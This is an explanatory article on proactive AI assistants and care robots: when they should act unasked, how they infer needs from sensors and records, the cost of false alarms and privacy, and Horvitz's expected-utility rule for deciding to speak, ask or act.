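# When an AI system should initiate interaction without being asked

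## What does it mean for an AI system to act without being asked?

Most AI systems act only when someone asks a question or gives an order. A growing number also speak, send messages or start work without being asked. Engineers call these systems proactive, and they range from chat assistants with access to a person's email to robots in the homes of older people.

For example, a robot in the flat of an 84-year-old woman who lives alone might see her standing in her dark kitchen at 3 a.m. She has not called out, and she has not moved for two minutes. She may have come for a glass of water, or she may be dizzy, or she may think that it is morning and somebody is coming to collect her. The robot could stay quiet, ask whether she is all right, or ring her daughter. Speaking might startle her into a fall. Ringing would wake the daughter and tell her something about her mother's nights that her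 mother may have wanted to keep private. Staying quiet is the best choice if the woman is thirsty but the worst if she is having a stroke, and the robot may not be able to tell the difference from the doorway.

### Initiative, requests and delegated work

*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) defines proactivity as anticipatory behaviour meant to address a user's needs, problems or opportunities without an explicit request. Initiative is a plainer word for the same thing. An approach is one occasion when a system contacts a person unasked, whether by speaking, sending a message, showing a notification or, if it is a robot, rolling into the room.

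Some researchers use a narrower definition. *Insights for Proactive Agents*, a 2025 position paper on household robots by Viswanath and Buschmeier, quotes a definition from work on dialogue systems in which the system acts ahead of a future situation. That fits a reminder to take an umbrella, but it fits the kitchen example less well because the trouble there may already have begun. The broader definition is therefore more useful here.

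If the woman says "call my daughter" and the robot places the call, it has answered a request. If she told it on Monday to remind her about her tablets every morning at eight, Tuesday's reminder is delegated work, even if it surprises her. Software agents do a good deal of delegated work while their users are elsewhere. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, added scheduled tasks to its Cowork agent in February 2026, and by July they could run with all of the user's devices offline, according to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026). Such tasks are still delegated, because someone chose them and set them up.

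The line between delegated work and initiative blurs when the assignment is open-ended. OpenAI sells a line of assistants called dots that can take on what the company calls "ongoing responsibilities", and *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives examples of both. Watching for apartments within a set budget is delegated work, since the user must have supplied the budget and wanted the search. Catching an unexpected rise in the user's internet bill and looking for a better deal is initiative, unless the user had already put the assistant in charge of household bills. In that case, the user delegated the area and left the assistant to decide what needed attention. The wider the delegation, the more of these judgements the system makes, and the less it helps to point out that the user agreed at the start.

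### Four decisions behind one approach

A system makes several decisions before asking even a short question like "Are you all right?", and it can get any one of them wrong while getting the others right.

An AI system that acts without being asked must first detect a need. For example, a robot in a kitchen at 3 a.m. must already be watching, and must use a camera and a microphone to tell whether a person is thirsty or dizzy. It must then decide whether to approach, because many real needs are too small to justify speaking to someone in the dark. Oh and colleagues list doing nothing among the actions an agent can select at each step, alongside starting work, deferring it and presenting a result. On that view, silence is a choice that can be judged good or bad like any other.

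When to act is also a separate decision. Oh and colleagues give the example of a researcher who is running experiments at nine in the evening. The agent finds that the draft paper lacks a summary and some ablations (runs that remove one component to see how much it mattered). Starting on them at once would take computing power from the main experiments and break the researcher's concentration. So the agent waits until night, runs the ablations, puts the results in the appendix, and presents the summary for review at the next session. The researcher already needed the help at nine, but it was better to do the work a few hours later and show it later still. Similarly, a robot that has noticed a clash between two medical appointments can wait until breakfast to mention it, but it can't wait if the woman may be about to fall.

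The last aspect is intervention depth, which is how far the system goes without being asked. Oh and colleagues distinguish three levels. A system can *prepare*, gathering or organising material without showing it to anyone or changing anything. It can *suggest*, offering help for the person to review. Or it can *execute*, acting without further confirmation. For the robot, preparing might mean having the daughter's number ready to dial, suggesting would be asking the woman whether she wants the light on or a call to her daughter, and executing would be placing the call.

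Depth and approach are separate, though easily confused. Preparing involves no approach. If the woman drinks her water and goes back to bed, she never learns that the robot had the number ready. Executing need not involve approaching her either, since the robot could call the daughter without speaking to the mother, and that may be the most intrusive option on the list.

The right depth also varies from task to task for the same person. In an example from Oh and colleagues, a software developer lets an agent edit test code freely but wants to review every change to the application itself. If a run of mistakes leads the developer to start reviewing the test edits too, the agent has evidence that the developer trusts it less and that it should not go as far on its own.

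There is some evidence that these are separate skills. Oh and colleagues built a testbed of ten scenarios, each lasting seven to ten simulated days, and used it to test 23 combinations of language model and harness (the software around a model that handles its tools, memory and permissions). Scores for finding and doing useful work correlated only weakly with scores for scheduling that work well (r = 0.31) and with scores for stopping at the depth the user preferred (r = 0.34), where 1 would be a perfect correlation. The users were simulated and 23 is a small sample, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Still, a buyer who knows only that an agent does excellent work knows little about whether it will choose a good moment or overstep.

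People seem to care about overstepping. In a companion study, Oh and colleagues presented scenarios to 30 participants, whose trust dropped sharply after the agent went to the wrong depth just once, even when its work was correct. Trust did not always recover when the agent returned to the depth they preferred.

### What sets the system off

Something has to prompt the search for a need, and Oh and colleagues sort the possibilities into three kinds of trigger.

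An AI system can act without being asked even while it is responding to a user's request. For example, a woman asks a robot what time it is, and the robot tells her and mentions that a ring on the stove is still on. Although she started the conversation, the robot brought up the stove without being asked about it.

An outside event can also prompt the system to act, such as movement in the kitchen at an odd hour, an email that changes a flight, or a price drop. Event triggers suit needs that arrive with a clear signal, but they miss anything that builds up slowly.

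The third kind of trigger is the system's own review of what it knows, without any outside prompt. A robot reviewing a month of nights might find that the woman has been up at three on most of them, a pattern that no single night would reveal. Such reviews can reveal needs that neither requests nor events would. They also use computing power on searches that may find nothing, as Oh and colleagues point out, and in a home they require somebody to keep a record of a person's nights.

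### From the Office Assistant to language-model agents

The best-known early attempt at initiative in consumer software is the Office Assistant, an animated character that Microsoft introduced with Office 97 and that most people remember as Clippy, the paperclip. It popped up unasked with lines such as "It looks like you're writing a letter", and users soon tired of the repetition, according to Tom's Hardware's *Clippy, Microsoft’s hapless Office assistant, was retired 25 years ago today* (2026). In April 2001 Microsoft (2001) announced that Office XP, due on 31 May, would ship with the character turned off by default. Lisa Gurry, a product manager, said the new software was so easy to use that nobody needed Clippy any more. InternetNews' *Microsoft Promoting Office XP’s Usability With Web Campaign* was more critical, describing the help as "largely unneeded" and its timing as often wildly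 inappropriate, such as when people were rushing to meet a deadline.

Those complaints point to two different faults. The software may well have detected correctly that someone was writing a letter, but it treated that as a sign that they needed help, and it interrupted them mid-sentence to offer it.

In 1999, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft published a rule for weighing the expected benefit of stepping in against the drawbacks. But the products that followed mostly took the safer course of waiting to be prompted. Viswanath and Buschmeier wrote in 2025 that home assistants, robots and virtual agents still usually act only in response to a command or some other stimulus. Chatbots built on language models began the same way. In September 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* announced that ChatGPT could now "start the conversation", with a feature that does research unprompted and delivers updates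 based on the user's past chats, feedback and connected apps such as a calendar.

Language models widened the range of needs that software can detect. Siegler (2026), in *Profoundly Proactive*, reports that the new assistants remind him to answer messages by a deadline stated somewhere in the text, and find old emails that bear on a question in a current thread. Siegler is an investor and blogger who likes these products, so his account shows what they do when they work well. Still, both examples depend on software that can read ordinary prose and connect one message with another, and that has permission to access his messages.

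### Products that take initiative in late 2026

Personal assistants are the most crowded category. Meta launched Muse in the United States in September 2026. Muse "can make suggestions unprompted", according to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), and can act on a detail the user mentioned only once. For example, it can turn a saved recipe video into a grocery list, or consider friends' dietary restrictions before sending dinner invitations. It also keeps working after the user closes the app and comes back to them when something changes. OpenAI followed on 29 September with dots, which *Introducing dots* presents as "always-on agents", and extended them to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide on 2 December.

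Anthropic opened a research preview of its own proactive agent, Claude Duet, on 21 October. *Anthropic introduces Claude Duet, a proactive AI agent for professionals* (Dotson, 2026) reports that the agent sends a short brief each morning on the most important items across the user's connected apps, and otherwise monitors messages and contacts the user only when something needs attention.

These assistants do many small things unasked but check with the user before larger ones. Muse asks before it sends an email or makes a purchase, and Duet asks before important actions. If a television that the user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, a dot can find the price drop and read the shop's price-match policy unasked, but it starts the refund request only once the user approves. In the vocabulary above, they prepare and suggest on their own initiative and mostly execute with permission.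 These accounts come from the makers or from launch coverage, so they describe the intended behaviour and don't show how often the suggestions are good.

Workplace agents add a complication because colleagues can see their unprompted messages. Claude Tag, which Anthropic released in June 2026, works inside the messaging service Slack, where staff can assign it tasks. Fortune (2026) reported that it also has an "ambient" mode, in which it updates employees without being asked and follows up on forgotten threads and tasks. Because Claude Tag operates in public channels, a reminder about a forgotten task can also show colleagues who forgot it.

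Companion apps, which people use for conversation and company, can also start a conversation, as can care robots such as ElliQ, a tabletop robot for older people. They address a different sort of need from an office assistant. A system that starts a conversation because its user may be lonely is acting on a guess about a state of mind, whereas a system can check whether a price has dropped.

### False alarms and missed needs

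A system that takes initiative can fail in two ways: a false alarm, when it approaches a person who doesn't need it to, and a missed need, when it stays silent even though the person needs help.

Suppose the woman stands in her kitchen on a hundred nights, and on two of them something is wrong. A robot that speaks every night will raise 98 false alarms, while one that never speaks will miss both bad nights. The silent robot is right on 98 nights and the other on only 2, yet the silent robot is no use to her. Making a robot more or less cautious about speaking only trades false alarms for missed problems, or the reverse. To reduce both, the robot needs better evidence about what is happening in the kitchen.

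False alarms do harm even when each one is trivial. Oh and colleagues note that people lose time reviewing and correcting work they never asked for, and lose trust when failures are repeated. Viswanath and Buschmeier add that anticipatory behaviour can irritate, distract or feel intrusive, and Siegler expects people to switch off an assistant that is too forward. Dotson notes that Duet is an early version and may still misread a thread or misjudge what is urgent.

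An unprompted suggestion can bother a user even when the system has guessed correctly what they need. Google has been testing an app called Dreambeans that, with permission, uses a person's Gmail, Calendar, Photos, YouTube and search history to write a few personalised stories each day. A Google product manager gave the example of a delivery notice for puppy treats, which led the app to bring up training tips that used them. Hutchinson (2026), in *Google tests proactive AI guidance app*, thought the idea possibly helpful, but also "a little intrusive, and maybe a little creepy". A new dog owner may want exactly those tips, but they also show the owner that software has been reading the delivery notices. The loss of privacy is therefore a drawback of unprompted suggestions even when they meet a real need.

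A system that speaks only when spoken to has drawbacks too. When it launched Pulse, OpenAI argued that a system which only answers questions is limited by what the user knows to ask, and always leaves the next step to the user. Siegler makes the related point that people who are told they can ask for anything end up asking for nothing. Both have something to gain from more active assistants, but Viswanath and Buschmeier, who work on robots that lay tables and load dishwashers, likewise find that waiting for a command causes delay and frustration when there is a problem to solve. Participants in the study by Oh and colleagues often turned down help that competed with what they were doing, but accepted it when the agent did the work overnight, even if the result needed correcting. People seem to object more to being interrupted than to the agent taking initiative, though a study of 30 people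 responding to scenarios can't settle this.

The argument is strongest for people who can't ask. The woman in the kitchen may be too confused to know that something is wrong, or unable to speak, and a robot that waits for a request won't help her. Missed needs are also harder for a developer to detect than false alarms. A false alarm leaves a dismissed notification or an angry review, but a missed need usually leaves nothing in the system's own records, because the system did nothing. A company that tunes its product by counting complaints will rarely learn about the people it failed to help.

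## How can a system tell that someone needs help?

A system has to infer whether a person needs help from records that don't measure it directly. A camera records light, a microphone records sound, and an assistant on a laptop has a log of windows, messages and calendar entries. From such records, the system can at best estimate the probability that the person needs help.

### From a signal to a probability

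To tell whether the woman standing in her kitchen at 3 a.m. needs help, the robot's software first has to turn video into a description, such as "a person has been standing still by the sink for two minutes," and then match that description to an activity. If she is fetching a glass of water, the glass should be out by now and the tap should be running. From the missing steps, the software estimates things a camera can't record, such as whether she knows where she is and what she came for. Even if she seems confused, the software hasn't established that she needs help, because someone can be muddled about the time and still drink her water and go back to bed.

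Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability in the light of new evidence, is easiest to follow with odds. With something wrong on two of the woman's hundred nights, the odds of trouble are 2 to 98 before the robot has seen anything. Suppose that a two-minute pause is three times as common on bad nights as on ordinary ones. The pause then multiplies the odds by three, to 6 to 98, which is a probability of about 6%. If she opens the same cupboard for the third time, and that is five times as common on bad nights, the odds rise to 30 to 98, or about 23%. (This treats the two signs as independent, which is generous. Someone who has lost the glasses will both pause and open cupboards, whatever the state of her memory.)

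A pause alone is weak evidence that someone needs help, because people can stand still when they are confused, when they are thinking, or when they have a sore hip. Work records are ambiguous too, since a programmer who has stopped typing may be stuck or just reading.

### COACH, a prompter for handwashing

COACH is a system that talks people with dementia through washing their hands. Its designers chose handwashing because it is fairly safe and people with dementia often have trouble planning and starting the steps. A camera above the sink tracks the hands and the towel, and a speaker and screen deliver prompts.

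*Automated Handwashing Assistance For Persons With Dementia Using Video* (Hoey, Poupart and colleagues, 2009) describes the decision model behind COACH, a partially observable Markov decision process. This is a method for choosing a series of actions when the true state can only be inferred from indirect evidence. The model has 207,360 possible states. Each combines facts about the task (whether the hands are dirty, soapy or clean, and whether the water is on) with facts about the person (how advanced their dementia is, whether they are currently aware of what they are doing, and what kind of prompt, if any, they respond to).

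COACH never observes these states directly. It keeps a probability for each, called a belief state, and revises the whole set as evidence comes in:

b′(t) ∝ Pr(o | t) × Σₛ Pr(t | s, a) b(s)

Here b(s) is the old probability of state s, a is what COACH last did, o is the new observation and b′(t) is the new probability of state t. The sum on the right predicts how likely state t is now, based on the old probabilities. The term in front of it then gives more weight to states that fit what the camera has just picked up.

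If the person's behaviour doesn't change for a fixed interval, COACH's model records a timeout as an observation, which lowers the probability that the person is aware of what they are doing. The model also takes COACH's own prompts into account when interpreting movements. Someone who takes their hands away from the tap unprompted has probably turned the water on. But if COACH has just prompted them to use the soap, they may have left the tap to follow the prompt, so the model no longer infers that they turned the water on.

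The researchers computed in advance a policy that assigns an action to each belief state. Finishing the wash earns a large reward, and every prompt carries a penalty. The penalty is larger for more specific prompts, because they can make people feel less independent, and for any prompt given when the person is probably aware. How probable a need must be before the system acts depends on these penalties, which the researchers set by hand.

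COACH has five possible actions, ordered from least to most intervention. It can simply keep observing. It can give a light verbal prompt, which uses the person's name, reminds them that they are washing their hands and asks "Can you turn the water on?" It can give a fuller, more concrete prompt, such as "try turning the silver knobs," or add a video of the action to that fuller prompt. Finally, it can call the carer.

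### What happened when people used it

*The COACH prompting system to assist older adults with dementia through handwashing* (Mihailidis, Boger and colleagues, 2008) describes a test of COACH with six residents of a care facility in Toronto, aged 73 to 92. Five had moderate dementia and one had severe. Each washed their hands once every weekday for eight weeks. For the first two weeks a carer helped as she normally would, and for the next two COACH took over while she watched from the hallway. Both phases then ran again.

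With COACH, the five people with moderate dementia completed an average of 4.9 of the five handwashing steps without human help, up from 4.4. They needed the carer 0.6 times per wash instead of 1.7. Performance dropped when the researchers took COACH away and recovered when they brought it back, so practice alone doesn't explain the gain.

These figures overstate the effect of the prompts a little, though. A step counted as independent if no human helped, even if COACH had prompted it, and the carer had instructions to hold back during the COACH phases. Only 30 of COACH's 147 correct prompts led the person to complete the step, although the woman with severe dementia accounted for more than half of the ignored prompts. Mihailidis and colleagues suggest that COACH may also have helped by waiting before it prompted. Participants sometimes carried on correctly after a pause of a few seconds,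 which was longer than most carers would have waited.

A trained rater compared COACH's responses with what each person was doing in the videos. Participants needed a prompt on 165 occasions, and COACH gave one on 147 of them, a sensitivity (the share of real needs that a system detects) of 89%. They needed no prompt on another 585 occasions, and COACH stayed silent on 433 of them, a specificity (the share of no-need occasions on which a system correctly does nothing) of 74%. The other 152 were false alarms, which made up about half of all its prompts.

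Most of those false alarms had the same cause. COACH unnecessarily told people to use the soap 107 times, and 59 of those times they had already finished all five steps and were mostly drying their hands. The designers had built the model so that its confidence that the wash was complete faded over time, which let it correct a mistaken conclusion. When someone dried their hands slowly, the model had time to revert to "not washed".

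False alarms irritated and confused people, and made them less likely to finish washing their hands even when later prompts were correct. One woman would ask what she had done and then tell COACH to "Shut up". Missed errors caused less frustration, but the person usually could not finish alone afterwards. Another woman skipped the soap almost every time and often answered the prompt with "No thank you, I don't want to". COACH had no speech recognition, so it could not distinguish a refusal from a memory lapse.

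Results from six people can't establish how well such a system works in general, and there is little other evidence. *Use of the physical environment to support everyday activities*, a systematic review of dementia research, found only three studies of handwashing, two of which tested prompters of this kind.

### A medication robot with graded help

Some later projects keep COACH's increasing levels of help and add a robot that can move. In *Assist-As-Needed*, Gangaraju, Inaparthy and colleagues (2025) programmed Pepper, a humanoid robot, to help people take their medicine. It offers three levels of help, following the occupational therapist's principle of giving no more than a person needs. Someone who forgets gets a spoken reminder. Someone who has mislaid the bottle also gets gestures. If someone can't manage the sequence, the robot leads them to the bottle and talks them through each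 step.

Twelve healthy adults, nine of them in their twenties, tested the robot in a task where they had to find an empty pill bottle in a cluttered laboratory and open it. They took an average of 91.8 seconds to find the bottle when the robot only gave spoken hints on request, and 29.7 seconds when the robot led them to it and pointed. They rated the guided version as slightly less work, at 14 compared with 20 on a 100-point scale.

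That shows that a guide helps people find things, but not that the robot can tell who needs guiding, because participants started the guidance themselves by pressing a button. They wore eye trackers because a person who looks at the bottle for a long time without picking it up may be confused, but the feature that would have prompted them when this happened was not yet active. Some found even the buttons for recording speech confusing, which suggests that users with dementia would struggle with them.

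### Signs of disorientation at home

Disorientation means losing track of the time, the place or who people are. Unlike handwashing, which has five known steps and a fixed location, it can happen anywhere in a home and has no set sequence to compare it with. In *Stakeholder Insights for Designing In-Home Social Robots for Dementia Disorientation Detection*, Akinrintoyo and Salomons (2026) interviewed 14 people about how they recognise it: four family carers, three professional carers and seven others who work in dementia care, including nurses and an occupational therapist. They interviewed nobody with dementia, so the findings describe how disorientation looks to other people.

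The carers noticed repeated questions, repeated phone calls, waiting for a meal at the wrong hour, being up at night and agitation in the late afternoon, and they rarely relied on a single mistake. They sometimes noticed confusion in conversation, as when one woman's relative talked as if it were five years earlier. Eleven of the 14 carers said confusion about time was the most common kind, and eight said nights were a particular problem. The confusion also came and went within a day. A person could read the time on a clock made for people with dementia and forget it soon afterwards.

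Twelve of the 14 were open to a robot that helped with this, as long as it supported people and didn't correct them. Carers said people often became overwhelmed or angry when told they were wrong about the time, and that they sometimes chose not to correct a mistake. Detecting disorientation is therefore only part of detecting that someone needs help. A woman who thinks it is Tuesday when it is Thursday is disoriented, but she may not need help unless she is about to go out for Tuesday's appointment.

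### Why most alerts can be wrong

Suppose a good detector of disorientation flags 90% of the hours in which a person is disoriented (its sensitivity) and stays silent in 95% of the hours in which they are not (its specificity). Suppose also that the person is disoriented in 2% of their waking hours.

Suppose a person is disoriented for 20 of 1,000 waking hours, which is about two months at 16 waking hours a day. A detector that alerts the family catches 18 of those 20 hours, but also raises a false alarm in 5% of the other 980, or 49 hours. The family gets 67 alerts, about one a day, and 18 of them (about 27%) are correct.

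The false alarms outnumber the real ones, even though the detector is working properly, because ordinary hours are so much more common than hours when someone needs help. Raising the sensitivity to 100% would only bring the share of correct alerts to 29%, while raising the specificity from 95% to 99% would bring it to 65%. When needs are rare, learning to recognize ordinary hours matters more than catching the last few hours when someone needs help.

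The assumed figures are not pessimistic. Akinrintoyo and Salomons cite a 2015 system that used location data to detect when older people were lost outdoors, with a detection rate of about 95% and a false-positive rate below 3%. At a 2% base rate and a 3% false-positive rate, about 39% of its alerts would be correct. About half of COACH's prompts were correct, but only because its users needed prompting on 22% of the occasions the rater scored. If they had needed it on 2% of occasions, about 7% of its prompts would have been correct at the same sensitivity and specificity.

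A system that makes a judgement every second has more chances to go wrong than one that makes a judgement every hour. Andrist, Bohus and colleagues (2026), in *Great! The Next Step Is*, used recordings of people who wore a headset while doing practical tasks such as binding a notebook. They had AI models judge every second whether a step was finished, so that an assistant could give the next instruction unasked. With video, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 82.6% of these queries correctly, the best score of any set-up. Yet in 47.9% of steps, its first "yes" came when the step was not correctly complete, and a single premature "yes" is enough to make the assistant give the next instruction too early.

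The same model did much better when it estimated how long a step would take and checked again only after that time. Premature instructions fell to 11% of steps, and the approach still saved about a third of the time that perfect timing would have saved. Andrist and colleagues left out slower reasoning models and had no live users, so the results are more useful for deciding how to query a model than for judging the best that AI can do.

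### Personal baselines and clarifying questions

The 2% in the example is an average over all hours, but a system with data about the person can use a more specific rate. If she is disoriented 10% of the time in the late afternoon, about two in three of the same detector's alerts are correct then.

A personal baseline, or a record of what is normal for one person, also affects how strongly a signal suggests that the person needs help. Finding the woman in the kitchen at three in the morning is hardly evidence of a problem if she gets up for water at that time every night, but it is much stronger evidence if she has slept through every night for a year. COACH used a baseline in a modest way by carrying its estimate of each person's level of dementia over from one day to the next.

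Baselines are less reliable in dementia care because the routines they are based on break down. Eight of the people Akinrintoyo and Salomons interviewed said that long-established routines had helped keep people oriented, and that confusion grew once those routines were lost. A system that keeps updating its baseline may gradually come to treat the decline it is supposed to detect as normal, but without any updates it will raise more and more alarms simply because the person's life has changed.

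The other way to improve a doubtful alert is to ask the person. Andrist and colleagues suggest that an assistant unsure whether a step is finished could say "are you ready?" instead of moving on. In the disorientation example, suppose the robot responds to each alert with a simple question, such as whether she is looking for something, and that disoriented people give a muddled answer 80% of the time and other people 10%. After a muddled answer, the probability that she is disoriented rises from 27% to about 75%. After a clear answer, it falls to about 8%. If the robot called the family only after muddled answers, they would get about 19 calls over those two months instead of 67, but would miss four more of the bad hours.

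Asking a question still means approaching the person, and 49 of the 67 questions would go to somebody who was fine. Asking also relies on an ability that dementia damages. COACH's designers did not require explicit feedback, such as pressing a button, because they thought it unreasonable to expect this of people with Alzheimer's disease. A confused person may say "I'm fine" out of politeness, and silence is hard to interpret. "Do you know what time it is?" would better distinguish people who are confused from those who are fine than "Are you looking for something?", but it sounds like a test, and the carers' accounts suggest that it could cause the distress it was meant to detect.

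### Inferring needs from work records

The problem is in some ways easier for office assistants, because their users can answer questions and much of the evidence is already text. For *ProAgentBench*, Tang, Tang and colleagues (2026) recorded more than 500 hours of computer use by volunteers, mostly students, taking a screenshot every second. They divided the recordings into 28,528 events, about a quarter of which involved an AI assistant such as DeepSeek or ChatGPT. Given the previous five minutes of activity, a model has to decide whether the person needs help now and, if so, what they would ask for. The correct answer is what the person actually did.

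DeepSeek-V3.2 had the best timing of the models given only a prompt. It made the correct decision 64.4% of the time, on a test where always saying "yes" would score about 50%. It caught 81% of the moments when people turned to an assistant, but 39% of its alerts were wrong. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, improved from 57.3% to 74.0% after further training on 741 examples of real behaviour, but only to 62.1% after training on the same number of examples invented by a language model. Real people consult assistants in bursts separated by long gaps, a pattern the invented data largely lacked. Even the best-trained version identified the type of help correctly only 42% of the time.

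Tang and colleagues found that giving models a structured record of the user's habits also improved timing accuracy, from 53.7% to 60.1%. Asking models to reason step by step had mixed results, partly because they tended to imagine future problems instead of judging what the user needed at that moment.

Those models are mostly from 2024 and 2025, and newer work has higher scores on different benchmarks. *Perceive Before Reasoning* (2026) trained a separate component to decide first whether to step in, before the system reasons about what to do. Its timing accuracy on ContextAgentBench was 91.3%, compared with 83.8% for the general-purpose model Qwen3.5-9B.

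More seriously, ProAgentBench equates needing help with opening a chatbot. If a student struggles for an hour without thinking to ask, the benchmark counts this as no need and penalizes a model that offers help. Yet helping people who don't know what to ask is a large part of the reason for AI systems to initiate interaction.

*Beyond Reactivity* (Pasternak, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2025) presents PROBE, a benchmark that tests whether a model can find needs of that kind. Each of its 1,000 synthetic cases contains around 80 emails, calendar entries and documents belonging to an invented employee, about 107,000 tokens (word fragments) in all. They include evidence of one important problem, such as a missed deadline, and that evidence is often spread over several documents. The model has to find the relevant documents, identify the problem and choose the one action out of about 25 that resolves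 it.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 did best, each with an end-to-end score of 40%. Both are 2025 models, so current ones may well do better. Three human annotators averaged 71% on identifying the problem and 67% on choosing the action, but they worked from summaries of about 1,000 tokens with the irrelevant documents removed. This spared them the searching, which is much of the difficulty.

*ProactBench* (2026), a later benchmark for initiative in conversation, describes PROBE as closer to answering questions over many documents. That seems partly right, because every PROBE case contains a problem and the model's task is to find it. An assistant in a real office must also recognise the many days on which nothing is wrong. PROBE can't measure false alarms on those days, and the base-rate example suggests that they would make up much of what users saw.

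### What the sensing costs in privacy

Almost everything that improves these estimates requires more observation. Learning what is normal for the woman's nights takes months of records of when she gets up. COACH needs a camera in the washroom. ProAgentBench captured volunteers' screens every second, and Tang and colleagues acknowledge that such data carries a risk of surveillance. They blocked banking, medical and other sensitive applications, used software to find personal details, and let the volunteers delete any screenshot without giving a reason. They also note that this filtering may tilt the data towards less private work. A model trained on it will have learned least about money and illness, even though these may be the areas where people most need help.

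What a system infers about someone can reveal more than what it records. COACH estimated how advanced each person's dementia was in order to choose its prompts. Hoey and colleagues stress that this estimate is not a clinical assessment, but note that the system could report it to carers. Mihailidis and colleagues suggest that a later version might help to detect decline. A device that someone accepted as help with washing their hands would then also be monitoring their cognition, so it matters what they, or the person deciding for them, agreed to. At work, Andrist and colleagues warn that if a system can detect when each step is finished, employers could use it to push people to work faster.

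Designers can collect less data. Gangaraju and colleagues had users press a button before speaking, so the robot was not always listening, and they plan to process video on the robot itself and keep a log of events instead of the footage. The button is a drawback in a system meant to notice needs, because a woman too confused to call for help is also unlikely to press it. Keeping only events interferes less with noticing needs. A record that she was in the kitchen at 3:04 and back in bed by 3:10 is enough to build a baseline, without storing pictures of her in her nightdress. Anyone who can read the log can still learn how she sleeps, and the carers and practitioners whom Akinrintoyo and Salomons interviewed expected people to differ in how much of that they would accept.

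## How should a system weigh helping against interrupting?

Whether a system should speak depends on how likely the person is to need help, how much good the help would do, and how much the interruption would take up their time or attention, annoy them or intrude on their privacy. Eric Horvitz's 1999 rule compares the benefit of helping with the burden of interrupting. *When Should the Agent Speak?*, An's survey of research on always-on assistants, argues that recent work on AI agents has rediscovered this burden only in fragments and hardly ever cites the older studies that had worked it out.

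### The expected-utility rule

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz considers a system that can either act or do nothing, and a person who may or may not have the goal the system could help with. Each of the four possible outcomes has a utility, a number from 0 to 1 for how good it is for the person.

For the robot in the kitchen, say that acting means turning on the light and coming over to help. The utilities might then look like this (the numbers are only an illustration):

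| | She needs help | She doesn't need help |
|---|---|---|
| Robot acts | 1 | 0.6 (false alarm) |
| Robot stays silent | 0.4 (missed need) | 1 |

The robot doesn't know whether she needs help, so it has to average over the two columns. If p is the probability that she does, the expected utility (EU) of each choice is:

EU(act) = p × u(act, need) + (1 − p) × u(act, no need)

EU(silent) = p × u(silent, need) + (1 − p) × u(silent, no need)

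The better choice is the one with the higher expected utility. When she needs help, acting beats silence by u(act, need) − u(silent, need), which is the loss from a missed need. When she doesn't, silence beats acting by u(silent, no need) − u(act, no need), which is the loss from a false alarm. The two choices are equally good when p × (loss from a missed need) = (1 − p) × (loss from a false alarm). Solving for p gives the threshold probability, which Horvitz calls p*:

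p* = loss from a false alarm ÷ (loss from a false alarm + loss from a missed need)

Here a false alarm loses 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 and a missed need loses 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, so p* is 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.6) = 0.4. The robot should act only if it estimates that the chance she needs help is above 40%.

The threshold for acting changes when circumstances change the utilities. Horvitz notes that an unwanted action is worse for someone concentrating on another task, which raises the threshold, while failing to give needed help is worse for someone in a hurry, which lowers it. A person rushing to meet a deadline is often both concentrating and in a hurry, so a system can't tell from the rush alone whether to raise or lower the threshold.

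### LookOut, a scheduling assistant

Horvitz illustrated the rule with LookOut, a prototype that added scheduling help to Microsoft Outlook. When the user opened an email, LookOut used a text classifier to estimate the probability that they would want to check their calendar or make an appointment. The researchers first trained the classifier on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. It could then keep learning from which messages led the user to open the calendar.

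When the probability that the user wanted help was low, LookOut did nothing, though the user could still click its icon. When the probability was moderate, it asked whether the user wanted help. When it was high, LookOut opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the user to correct and save. If it couldn't work out the exact time of a meeting, it showed the most likely day, week or month, because Horvitz thought it was better to do less and get it right than to leave the user with a mistake to undo.

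LookOut also tried to make wrong guesses less disruptive. In one mode, an animated character asked the question aloud, and the user could say "go away" or close the message. If the user didn't answer, the character made an apologetic gesture and disappeared, after a wait that depended on how likely it was that the user wanted help. The researchers had also measured how long people read a message before turning to the calendar. People spent longer on longer messages, up to a point, so LookOut delayed its offer until the user had probably finished reading. Clippy's critics had complained about this aspect of its timing. LookOut shows how to build the rule into a product, but Horvitz reports no trial of whether it saved people time.

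### Asking before acting

LookOut's middle option, asking, adds a third line to the calculation. Asking is usually a smaller nuisance than an unwanted action, but not as good as simply doing what the person wanted. Suppose that it has a utility of 0.85 whether or not the woman needs help. With the utilities in the table, the three options come to:

EU(silent) = 1 − 0.6p

EU(ask) = 0.85

EU(act) = 0.6 + 0.4p

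The robot should stay silent when p is below 0.25, ask when p is between 0.25 and 0.625, and act when p is above 0.625. Without the option of asking, it would have stayed silent at p = 0.27, which is below the 0.4 threshold for acting. With that option, it should ask, though the margin is small. If asking were worth 0.83 instead of 0.85, it should stay silent.

Now suppose that a missed need might be a stroke, so that its utility is 0 instead of 0.4. The expected utility of silence becomes 1 − p, and asking is better from 15% upwards. The second threshold stays at 62.5%, because neither asking nor acting involves missing the need. For the 27% alert, the figures are:

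| Utility of a missed need | Stay silent | Ask | Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.838 | 0.850 | 0.708 |
| 0 | 0.730 | 0.850 | 0.708 |

The evidence is the same in both rows, but the case for asking is ten times as strong in the second.

Asking a question is useful because the answer may change what the system does next, which a flat value of 0.85 does not capture. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that estimates the value of each question it might ask. The agent imagines the possible answers, works out the best action after each one, and averages the results. The question's value is the improvement over acting on what the agent already knows, and the agent asks only if that value is greater than the burden on the user.

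The clarifying question from the disorientation example can serve as the robot's question here. After a muddled answer, the probability of a need is about 75%, so the robot should act, with an expected utility of about 0.90. After a clear answer, the probability is about 8%, so the robot should stay silent, with an expected utility of about 0.95. Weighting these utilities by the probability of each answer gives 0.94, compared with 0.84 for staying silent without asking. The question is therefore worth asking if being asked lowers her utility by less than about 0.10. If the robot would do the same thing whatever she said, the question would have no value as a source of information, though it might still be kind.

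Dong and colleagues tested the method on tasks with different stakes, such as guessing an animal and diagnosing an illness, with ten times the reward for a correct diagnosis. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. But the researchers chose the penalty for asking a question themselves, so the tests show that an agent can respond sensibly to a given penalty without showing that the penalty was right.

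### Waiting for a better moment

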